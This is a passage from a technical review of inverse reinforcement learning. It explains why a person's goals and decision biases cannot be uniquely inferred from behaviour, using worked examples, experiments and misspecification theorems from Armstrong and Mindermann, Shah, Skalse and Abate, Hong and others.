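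The choice of language for measuring simplicity matters less for prediction, because data eventually rules out theories that make wrong predictions, whatever advantage the language gave them at the start. Pairs of goals and decision models that generate the same policy always make the same predictions about behaviour, so more data can't correct for the choice of language.

Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward, which reverses the sign of the reward function. In a language with a built-in command for minimising and none for maximising, (−p, −R) can be slightly shorter than (p, R). A simplicity prior might then favour the reversed pair only because of the commands the language's designer chose to include.

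Kokotajlo worried that the shortest program for a person's policy might simulate an entire universe until somebody in it wrote the policy down. Such a program would take an extremely long time to run, so he suggested that a speed prior, which penalises programs for slowness as well as length, might suit a finite mind better.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the running time itself. The indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy, so neither measure penalises it much. The greedy pair is slower because it runs the policy once for every available action to compare their rewards. With two actions, this doubles the running time, which adds only one bit to the logarithmic measure. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way to avoid the delay if the human model can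 read the reward function's code: the model detects code that only rewards following a policy, and runs that policy once.

The speed prior therefore doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. But Kokotajlo's objection applies here too, because the reasonable pair might have the best combination of shortness and speed.

Limiting the complexity of only one part doesn't help either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair has a very simple human model. Some have suggested requiring the two parts to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could split the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each. In the kitchen, this might mean treating the person as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

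### Whether there is a true pair to find

This argument stems from a disagreement about whether a person has a true reward function at all. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two views of a similar question about beliefs. On one view, having a certain belief is like having a virus, an objective matter that an observer can get right or wrong. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging.

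Armstrong takes the second kind of view about preferences. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he says that having a preference is an interpretation that an observer chooses for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. He builds on Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works well for predicting the outcome when the AI system AlphaZero plays Go. The purpose of Armstrong's "preference stance" is instead to find out what somebody wants in order to satisfy it. A pair can be good for only one of these purposes. The greedy pair, for example, is useful only for prediction.

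The best argument for this view is that it explains why separating goals from mistakes feels so easy. Armstrong suggests that evolution gave people the ability to model others using their own goals and reasoning. To someone with this ability, "Thor is angry" seems a simple explanation of thunder, but for a machine without it, that explanation is much more complex than electromagnetism. Similarly, an AI system might predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong says that it "would not be wrong".

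Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measurements of whether an agent has a goal only show how well a formal model fits the agent. For example, a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Testing it with other foods would rule out some of these possibilities but raise others, because one can always describe the goal in finer detail. This difficulty is milder than the one posed by the reversed pair, because somebody who wanted to help the mouse could give it the cheese whichever of the three it wanted.

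If Armstrong is right, no amount of data about a person will reveal the correct pair of goals and decision model to a system that lacks human judgement. Researchers would have to build that judgement in, and could check the result only against what people think, as Evans and colleagues did with their inferences about people walking to lunch. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour can ignore this problem, but the predictions will still have limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, assuming the agent is guided by an internal model of the world.

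A commenter called Veedrac defended the opposite view. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of agony and thinks anyone who denies this is wrong about the world. On this view, a preference isn't subjective just because many mathematical models can describe it. Similarly, a temperature scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and simplicity hardly favours either, but some things really are hotter. Anders Celsius's original scale gave hotter things lower numbers, with water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100.

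A strong reply to the sign reversal is that, if −R is read as a cost the person tries to minimise, the reversed pair describes the same person with a different sign convention. The pair makes a different claim only if −R stands for what the person wants, and the mathematics doesn't determine which reading to use. Veedrac would settle this by looking at the person's actual likes and dislikes. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer wouldn't attribute any specific set of preferences to people, and that it was enough for people to have preferences in a subjective sense.

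Veedrac's view also suggests looking inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann write a program for each explanation of the poker player's call. One program calls if her estimated chance of winning is above a half, and the other calls if it is below a half, so someone who could read the program could tell whether she wanted to win or lose. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance, and the quantities in a brain aren't labelled.

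Researchers have started to examine AI systems this way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses an agent's behaviour against both its internal beliefs and the real situation.

If Veedrac is right, a model of a person can predict their behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about them, and evidence about brains or experiences could show that it is wrong. Simplicity might then be more useful, because the observer would be looking for the simplest explanation of both the brain and the behaviour.

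Dennett takes a position between these two, which he calls mild realism. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful for describing real forces. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. By this standard, talk of beliefs and desires describes something real, because people use it to predict each other successfully.

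But Dennett's standard allows several descriptions of the same data to be real at once. A reasonable pair and its reversal can both be far shorter than a list of everything the person does, so the standard doesn't distinguish between them. In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse proposes a stricter standard, based on the length of the shortest program that could interpret the physical system as an instance of the pattern. This could favour a pair whose parts correspond simply to parts of the brain, if such a pair exists.

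The simplest explanation may not be the right one. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) considers the possibility that an agent's representation of the world and its sense of what is desirable emerge together from its goal, instead of being separate components. Such an agent would have no separate reward function for an observer to find.

Economists have a similar dispute about "preference purification", the attempt to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. *The econ within or the econ above* replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent if rationality means having consistent attitudes rather than reasoning in a particular way. Removing inconsistencies could still leave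 more than one consistent set of preferences, and somebody would have to choose between them.

Facts about the mind could settle only part of the snack example. A good enough study of the brain might reveal a false belief or a habit, or measure how little weight the person gives to their later health. It would be harder to measure whether that low weight is a mistake.

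## What happens when both are learned together

A program can estimate the human model and the reward function from the same record of behaviour by searching for the pair that makes the record most probable. It returns a pair even when many others fit equally well. Something other than the behaviour then determines which pair it returns, usually a prior, the point where the search started, or a restriction that the researchers built in.

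### How a prior chooses between equal fits

Unknown noise is the easiest case to follow, because choices between two options reveal only the product of β and ΔR. Suppose a person takes the snack on 99% of evenings. The odds are 99 to 1, so β ΔR = ln 99 ≈ 4.6. On a graph of β against ΔR, the pairs with this product form a curve. A Bayesian observer starts with probability spread over the whole graph, and it concentrates near the curve as the observer sees more evenings. The data don't distinguish between points on the curve, so how the probability is distributed along it depends on the prior.

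Suppose the observer assumes that both numbers are positive and has independent normal priors on ln β and ln ΔR. Both priors are centred on zero, which corresponds to β = 1 and ΔR = 1, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. Unlimited data fix only the sum:

ln β + ln ΔR = ln 4.6 ≈ 1.53.

The most probable point on this line is the one with the smallest value of

(ln β)² / 1² + (ln ΔR)² / 0.5².

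That point divides the 1.53 in proportion to the two variances, 1 and 0.25. This gives ln β ≈ 1.22 and ln ΔR ≈ 0.31, or β ≈ 3.4 and ΔR ≈ 1.4. The observer attributes most of the person's consistency to careful choosing only because the prior let β vary more than ΔR. Swapping the standard deviations gives β ≈ 1.4 and ΔR ≈ 3.4, so the observer infers a preference 2.5 times as strong from the same evenings.

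Under the original prior, even unlimited data leave a 95% interval for β from 1.4 to 8.1. As β rises across that interval, ΔR falls from 3.3 to 0.6. A program that reports only the most probable pair of values omits this range. The most probable value also depends on the scale, since the probability density for ln β peaks at β = 3.4 but the density for β peaks at 2.8.

Many programs have no explicit prior and use gradient descent, which starts with a guess and improves the fit in small steps. In this example, each step changes β in proportion to ΔR and ΔR in proportion to β, which keeps β² − ΔR² constant if the steps are small enough. The point on the curve where the search ends therefore depends on the starting guess. The table shows three searches that start with no preference (ΔR = 0).

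| Starting β | Final β | Final ΔR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 3.31 | 1.39 |
| −1 | −2.26 | −2.03 |

All three results predict the snack on 99% of evenings. The last is another case of the sign reversal. If the starting β is as likely to be negative as positive, half the searches end with a reversed preference, and the inferred preferences average to zero.

### A test with simulated people

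*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports an early direct test of joint learning, with a neural network as the human model. The simulated people moved around 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties, and each move could slip sideways.

One simulated person was optimal. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naive and one sophisticated, and another looked only a few steps ahead. An overconfident one overestimated the probability of each move's most likely outcome, and an underconfident one underestimated it. Adding a version of each with Boltzmann noise brought the total to 12 demonstrators.

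The standard way to plan in such a grid is value iteration, which calculates each square's value by repeatedly looking one step further ahead. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network with the same structure that learns from examples how value spreads between squares. Gradient descent can adjust both the network and its input rewards, so the researchers could train either one with the other fixed, or both together.

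Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations from one demonstrator. A demonstration was a complete policy for one grid, and each grid had its own reward function. The researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in all the grids, and they tried two algorithms:

- **Known rewards first.** The algorithm sees the true rewards for 7,000 grids and uses them to train the network. It then freezes the network and infers the rewards for the other 1,000.
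- **Joint training from a rational start.** The algorithm sees no true rewards. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, uses it to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

For comparison, they also trained the network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then kept the network fixed while inferring rewards. They scored every method by the share of the maximum true reward earned by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function. Shah told Filan (2020), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that a good score mostly required finding the best square and that a random reward function would score about zero.

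The last column of the table gives the published averages. The other two columns average the published scores separately for the six demonstrators without Boltzmann noise and the six with it.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network, assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Fixed network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Known rewards first | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
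| Joint training from a rational start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Joint training without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Joint training from a rational start beat both fixed assumptions on average. But it barely beat assuming optimality when the demonstrator was noise-free, and only slightly beat assuming Boltzmann rationality when the demonstrator was noisy. An observer who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and chose the matching fixed network, would have averaged 85.7%. Most of the advantage of joint training could therefore come from detecting noise, with little learned about the biases.

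The algorithm that used known rewards gave better evidence that a network can learn a bias. For the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, it scored 98.5% and 98.8%, against 75.8% and 77.0% for joint training. Joint training was slightly ahead on average for the other ten demonstrators. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more. The paper suggests that joint training benefited from starting with a rational model, which was roughly right for most of these demonstrators.

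Starting the network as a rational planner acts as a prior, but the strength of that prior depends on the size of the training steps and the length of training. Filan suggested penalising the network for moving away from the optimal planner, and Shah agreed that this would probably be easier to control.

### Why the learned rewards became worthless

Without the rational start, joint training scored 2.6%. Alternating between training the network and training the rewards scored −3.9%. Shah attributes this drop in performance to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

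A second set of measurements supports this explanation. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and checked how often each learned pair predicted the demonstrator's actions. Joint training without the rational start predicted best for all 12 demonstrators, with 62 to 73% of actions correct, against 56 to 64% with the rational start. The search had therefore found a pair that fitted behaviour well even in changed grids, but the pair's reward function was useless for planning, so predictive accuracy would have been a bad basis for choosing a method. The exact planner predicted only 20 to 26% of actions, where guessing among the five available would get 20%, yet its reward functions were the best of all for demonstrators without noise.

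The score without the rational start was 2.6 ± 3.7 for each of the 12 demonstrators, which fits less well with non-identifiability. If the search had settled on a different arbitrary pair for each demonstrator, the scores should have differed at least slightly. The identical scores suggest that planning for the learned rewards led to the same behaviour whoever gave the demonstrations. This could happen if the network learned to ignore the rewards, like the indifferent model, so that changing them wouldn't improve the fit. It could also happen if the search got stuck or the code had a fault. Non-identifiability predicts the collapse, but these results don't rule out a failure of optimisation. Comparing the reward functions from several random starts would help, because non-identifiability predicts that very different ones will fit equally well.

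### What the network cost

The paper's main conclusion is pessimistic. Shah and colleagues say that the benefit of learning the human model is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network in place of an exact planner. Their evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator without noise. An exact planner, a smoothed form of value iteration, scored 98.1% there, while the paper's text gives 86.9% for known rewards and 86.2% for the algorithm without them. (The full results give 88.5% for joint training and 86.2% for the version that trains the two parts in turn.)

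The exact planner also did better than joint training for the five biased demonstrators without noise, although it modelled none of their biases. For noisy demonstrators, it mostly did worse. It scored only 8.7% for the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9%, well below both learning algorithms. The verdict therefore holds for demonstrators without noise, but not for the whole set. A fairer test of how much the network lowered the scores would give the exact planner the correct model of each demonstrator, including the noise, but the published table does not report this.

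The paper's stated central limitation is that all the demonstrators were simulated. Simulation let the researchers check the inferred rewards against the true ones, a check that would usually be unavailable in a study of real people.

### Several people with one reward function

Later systems often get extra information by assuming that several people, or several sets of demonstrations, share a reward function. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator i a rationality coefficient βᵢ and a personal bias εᵢ. This person acts on

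βᵢ (r + εᵢ),

where r is the reward function that everybody shares. Behaviour gives information only about the whole expression, so many combinations of r, βᵢ and εᵢ fit equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones but isn't the only one. They also point out that nothing in the basic method prevents it from setting r to zero and explaining each person entirely by their own bias.

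Their practical version penalises large biases, so it puts as much as possible of what people have in common into r. This works if people make different mistakes, but it treats a shared mistake as a goal. Suppose three housemates with β = 1 would all be better off with the fruit by 1, but feel pulls of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6 towards the snack. Their choices then favour the snack by 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. The penalty, which is the sum of the squared biases, is smallest if r favours the snack by 1.0 and the biases are 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The method removes only the differences between the housemates, so r favours the snack even though all three would be better off with the fruit.

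In the grid experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases at random from a distribution centred on zero, so the demonstrators shared no systematic bias. With five demonstrators at a time, their method did 30.3% better on average than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which treats everyone as the same expert. They also combined a trained program's play with recordings of people playing *Space Invaders* and *Qbert*, and the method scored 17% higher than a version without the coefficients and biases. These scores show that the method can make better use of mixed data, but not whether it separated goals from mistakes, because the researchers examined the inferred rewards only in the grids and give no guarantee of recovering the true ones.

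*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses two batches of demonstrations from the same person. A robot first watches unguided demonstrations, then directs the person's attention to features that the first batch left unclear and asks for a second batch. The method gives each batch its own set of rationality coefficients and assumes that both share the same reward function.

If each coefficient multiplies the weight on one feature, the two batches show how much more attention the person paid to that feature the second time, but the weight is still known only up to scale. Fixing the scale requires another assumption, for example that a person gives full attention to a feature that has just been pointed out to them.

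Sharing a reward function across batches also requires the human model to stay the same within each batch. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning a person's errors assume the person's policy stays fixed. Somebody who is still learning a task doesn't fit that assumption, because their early mistakes and later successes come from different policies.

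### Learning how far people look ahead

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied joint learning to records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method, SC-AIRL, infers both a reward function and how far ahead people plan in each situation. They impose several restrictions to choose among combinations of the two that fit the records equally well.

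SC-AIRL uses only a few planning depths, such as 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the road crossing. It trains a separate policy for each depth, and all the policies share one reward function. Each policy counts rewards up to its depth and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. The method also leaves out the standard version's separate potential-shaping term, but this alone doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a reward that depends on the state and the action can contain the same shaping.

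The order of training matters most for how SC-AIRL divides its explanation of behaviour between rewards and depth. SC-AIRL first learns the reward function and the policies with equal weight on every depth. It then freezes them and fits a component that sets how much weight each depth gets in each state. Kim, Jeong and colleagues report that this order imitated people's choices better than training everything together. It also means that the method learns the rewards as if people used all depths equally in every state, then uses depth to explain what the rewards do not. Training in a different order could attribute more or less of the same behaviour to the rewards.

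SC-AIRL predicted 64.7% of actions in the road-crossing task and 71.8% on the highway, while a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. Plain behavioural cloning, which infers no goals, did better than both, with 68.9% and 79.4%. The rewards inferred by SC-AIRL and the standard method had average correlations with each other of about 0.75 and 0.86 in the two tasks. Letting the depth of foresight vary therefore changed the inferred rewards only moderately, though this agreement doesn't show that either set of rewards is right.

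Kim, Jeong and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with questionnaires, which is a better test because the answers don't come from the behaviour the method fitted. The results are suggestive at most. People whose inferred depth varied less reported more anxiety (p = 0.033), but the link was weaker after adjusting for how well people did at the task (p = 0.108). After the same adjustment, more impulsive people showed a larger change in inferred depth when near another vehicle, clearly on the highway (p = 0.003) and less clearly at the road crossing (p = 0.080). However, estimates of this change from repeated training runs on the highway data agreed only weakly with each other.

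### Language models as human models

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want and how they go wrong, so it can supply assumptions that a record of actions lacks. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses one in a task where a person and a robot build something together but see the target from different sides. For each target the person might have in mind, the language model generates plausible actions. The robot compares these with what the person did and said, and updates its beliefs about the target. It infers only the goal. The language model's predictions serve as a fixed human model, so the robot will misread somebody who pursues a goal in a way that doesn't match them.

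In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) instead use a language model that can also process images to suggest possible goals. Given one to three demonstrations of a chore, the model proposes short programs that describe what the person was trying to do, such as putting the utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A conventional planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that were the goal. For this scoring, they assume that the person is approximately rational, with Boltzmann noise in both the choice of plan and the movements. They say that so many programs can describe the same demonstration that the search is degenerate without a prior, which they supply using the model's proposals.

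The robot that checked how rational the demonstrations were succeeded more often in new scenes than systems that planned with a language model but didn't make this check. The gain was 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. Someone deliberately showing a robot how to do a chore has good reason to act sensibly, so it is much safer to assume sensible behaviour here than when someone is choosing evening snacks.

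AutoToM goes further and lets a language model help to choose the structure of the human model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, designed it to answer questions about what people want, believe or will do next. The language model proposes which mental variables matter, such as goals and beliefs, suggests possible values for them and estimates how likely each one makes the observed actions. AutoToM then gives the resulting human model a score:

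score = −(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of mental variables).

The uncertainty is the entropy of the answer, which is zero when one answer is certain, and α sets the penalty for each extra variable. AutoToM adds a variable only if this raises the score, and it can also bring in earlier events. Zhang and colleagues report the best results to date on several benchmarks. The questions in these benchmarks have agreed answers, and a richer model can often make the answer clearer.

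The same rule can work badly when the behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose a human model with only goals gives a 90% chance that the person in the kitchen prefers the snack, and adding the possibility that they think it is a health bar lowers this to 60%. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.67, and the rule also penalises the extra variable, so AutoToM would keep the simpler model and its more confident answer. The rule favours models that are more certain about the goal, even when nothing in the evidence shows that the person knows what is in the snack.

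## How errors in a fixed human model become errors in the inferred goals

Most researchers avoid the problems of joint learning by choosing a human model in advance and inferring only the reward function. This gives them a definite answer, but it does so by selecting one of the many pairs of human model and reward function that fit the behaviour. Any errors in the chosen model then become errors in the inferred reward function.

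For an entropy-regularised person, a short calculation shows how. Let the person's discount factor be γ, while the observer assumes γ'. The general formula for sequential choices gives a reward function that fits the behaviour exactly under either value. If both reward functions use the same value function V, subtracting one from the other gives

r'(s,a) − r(s,a) = (γ − γ') E[V(s')].

The inferred reward for an action is therefore the true reward plus an error proportional to the value of the states it leads to. An observer who overestimates the person's patience expects them to give up a lot of immediate reward to reach good future states. The observer then infers that the actions leading to those states are less rewarding in themselves than they are.

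In the biscuit cupboard example, a person with a discount factor of 0.5 enjoys shopping, which has a reward of 0.66. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers a reward of −0.79 from the same evenings. A helper who acted on this estimate would arrange deliveries and take away a trip that the person likes.

### From a wrong model to a wrong decision

Steinhardt and Evans give an everyday example of this problem in a 2017 essay. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know all the relevant facts can't explain the trip by a wish for coffee, so the observer infers another motive, such as a liking for walks. An assistant built on this model might suggest a longer route next time instead of telling the person the opening hours.

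Their most detailed case is about procrastination. A simulated person has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the task carries a penalty of 1, and finishing it brings a reward R, minus a small amount for each day of delay. A perfect planner would do the task on the first day or never. The simulated person waits until the last possible day.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two human models on this behaviour. One assumed an optimal planner with an unknown amount of noise, and the other also allowed hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the model without hyperbolic discounting gave a very high probability that R was less than 1, which would mean that the person didn't care enough about the paper to write it. An assistant that relied on this estimate might cancel the reminders or tell the editor not to expect anything. The model with hyperbolic discounting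 never gave a high probability that the person didn't care.

When the person finally did the work, the estimate of R under the simpler model went back to roughly where it had started. That model could explain the whole sequence only by assuming a lot of noise, and very noisy behaviour contains little information about R, so the observer learned almost nothing in nine days about how much the paper mattered.

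### Why a good fit gives no warning

An observer cannot always detect a wrong human model from its predictions. In the biscuit cupboard example, the wrong discount factor reproduces every percentage exactly when paired with a flexible enough reward function.

Predictive accuracy can also mislead when the reward function is less flexible. Steinhardt and Evans imagine somebody who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who assumes that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly on 99% of the days. An observer who understands the goal but makes small mistakes about how the person pursues it, such as expecting rest on two days when they work, predicts correctly on only 98%. Anyone who chose between the two explanations by accuracy would pick the wrong one, and might then try to help by finding the person more boring tasks.

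One objection is that an observer who understands the goal can make finer predictions, such as which chapters a student will read before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring. They point to language modelling, where linguistic theory suggested that models based on the tree structure of sentences should predict text best, but the most successful models at the time treated text as a plain sequence of words.

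### Which errors are harmless

Some errors in the human model don't matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which ones. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed human model, f, and the way the person actually decides, g. If the person's reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and infers some reward function R_H for which

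f(R_H) = g(R*).

They call f robust to misspecification with g if every R_H that can result is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires f to differ from g, to be able to produce every policy that g produces, and to lead to a reward function equivalent to R* when f is correct.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies in the given environment or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter meaning matters if a helper can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

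A short proof identifies all the harmless errors. Assume that f can produce every policy that g produces and leads to an equivalent reward function when it is correct. Then f is robust to g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

where t is some rule that replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. If g has this form, then f(R_H) = g(R*) means that f(R_H) = f(t(R*)). R_H is therefore equivalent to t(R*), which is equivalent to R*. For the other direction, choose for each R a reward function t(R) that gives f(t(R)) = g(R). One always exists, because f can produce every policy that g produces. Robustness then says that t(R) is equivalent to R.

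A wrong human model is harmless only when the person acts exactly as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 acts like someone with β = 1 and rewards twice as large. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so an observer's mistaken assumption that β = 1 does no harm.

Skalse and Abate apply this to the standard models:

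| Assumed human model | Inferred optimal policies are right if | Inferred ranking of all policies is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the model is exactly correct | no guarantee, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | the only possible error is in β |
| Entropy-regularised | no simple description | the only possible error is in the weight on randomness |

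The Boltzmann-rational model performs best. A person who picks the better option 80% of the time, however close the options are in value, violates the Boltzmann formula. An observer who assumes the formula still always identifies the better option and is wrong only about how strongly the person prefers it. But the observer will infer the wrong preference if a systematic mistake makes a worse option the most common choice, as with the person who reaches into the nearer drawer.

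The tolerance for a wrong β seems to conflict with the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, where a wrong β led to worse results. Their robot had only a few pieces of feedback and a fixed unit of reward, whereas Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and ignore the unit.

### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

The same paper finds that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong dynamics. Its definition of robustness treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it can't distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses a distance between reward functions instead.

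To calculate this distance, they first replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in ways that don't affect the ranking of policies in the given environment, such as potential shaping. They then scale both results to length 1 and halve the distance between them. The final distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, and so are almost all pairs. A small distance guarantees a small regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

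If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. This holds for any human model that gives the same policy after potential shaping, in any environment where actions make a difference.

A small example shows the mechanism. On the way home, somebody can go straight there, which is worth 0, or stop at a market first. Their choices show that the market route is worth 0.8 more. The observer assumes γ = 0.9, but the person's discount factor is 0.91. Two reward functions that fit under the observer's assumption are:

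| Reward for going to the market | Reward for going home from there | Value of the route at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 89 | −98 | 0.8 | −0.18 |

Potential shaping turns the first row into the second by adding 90 to the reward for the first step and subtracting 100 from the reward for the second. These changes cancel at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.91 they lower the value of the route by 1, so the best plan becomes going straight home. If the observer had assumed the correct discount factor, every reward function that fit would have given the same best plan.

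An error of 0.01 reverses the conclusion only because the second row contains very large rewards that almost cancel. If the observer knew that every reward lay between −3 and 3, shaping the first row could lower the route's value by only about 0.04, and stopping at the market would remain the better plan.

An observer can also infer the wrong goals by misjudging what a person believes their actions will do. Suppose someone steers a cart across a dry floor that they believe is icy. They think that pressing "right" sends the cart right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and that the other buttons slip in the same way. They usually press "right". The observer wrongly assumes that they know the floor is dry, and so infers that they like moving right. But they might dislike moving straight right (a reward of −1) and love moving diagonally to the right (2), with the opposite tastes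 on the left. On ice, pressing "right" would be worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average. On the dry floor it is worth −1, so a helper who kept pressing it would keep moving the cart in a direction the person dislikes.

This example adapts one by Skalse and Abate, who prove that no model with the usual properties can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the assumed dynamics are wrong at all. Here too, a smaller error has the same effect only if the person's preferences are more extreme. If the person thought the cart slipped only 1% of the time, moving diagonally to the right would have to be worth 199 for the same reversal.

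These results concern guarantees, which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that inference could still work for most reward functions, and that ruling some out in advance could restore the guarantee. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But an observer who rules out reward functions has to be sure that the person's true one is not among them.

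### When a better human model guarantees a better reward function

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the error in the inferred reward function shrinks as the human model improves. The reward function has parameters θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure the error in the reward function by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data from another and is zero when the two are the same.

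Their first result applies to any problem with continuous actions, any record of behaviour and any assumed human model. In every such case, a person can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and the observer will still get their reward function badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The observer sees a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but the person has a quirk that gives numbers in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times the weight they have in the model. If the interval is narrow enough, the person still almost never chooses a number in it, so the human model is almost exactly right.

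Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice because they designed the quirk around the recorded actions. They require each recorded action to be the person's most likely one, but this is a weak requirement when actions are continuous. The number 1 has the highest probability density, yet this person would hardly ever produce such a record.

Their second result is positive. It assumes that the data single out one best θ and that the human model is strongly log-concave. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

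(2/c) × the divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one.

Suppose there is unlimited data, and let L(θ) be the average negative log-probability that the assumed model gives to the observed actions. The inferred parameters minimise L. Because L curves upwards by at least c, its value at the true parameters exceeds this minimum by at least c/2 times the squared error in the inferred parameters. L at the true parameters also exceeds the lowest value that any human model could achieve by exactly the divergence. The minimum of L can't be below that lowest value, so the squared error is at most 2/c times the divergence.

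Log-concavity rules out people who become less likely to take an action as a reward grows and then more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception to this seemingly mild assumption. In a 3 × 3 grid, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

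In the drawer example, the person prefers the fruit by 1, but a pull of 2.39 towards the nearer drawer makes them take the snack on 80% of evenings. An observer who leaves out the pull infers that they prefer the snack by 1.39, an error of 2.39. Given the true preference, the observer's model predicts the snack on only 27% of evenings, so the divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions is 0.61. The smallest value of c between the true and inferred preferences is 0.16, so under the bound the error can be at most 2.8.

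The observer can't calculate that divergence, because it compares the two human models at the true reward function, which the observer doesn't know. The theorem shows that a sufficiently accurate human model leads to accurate inferences about goals, but the observer can't use it to check whether a particular model is accurate enough.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular mistakes. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ', it is at most

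2 |A| R_max |γ' − γ*| / ((1 − γ')(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. The bound falls to zero as the mistake disappears, but it can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it guarantees only that the divergence is below 500. A divergence of 0.61 was enough to reverse the preference between snack and fruit.

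### Experiments with simulated and real people

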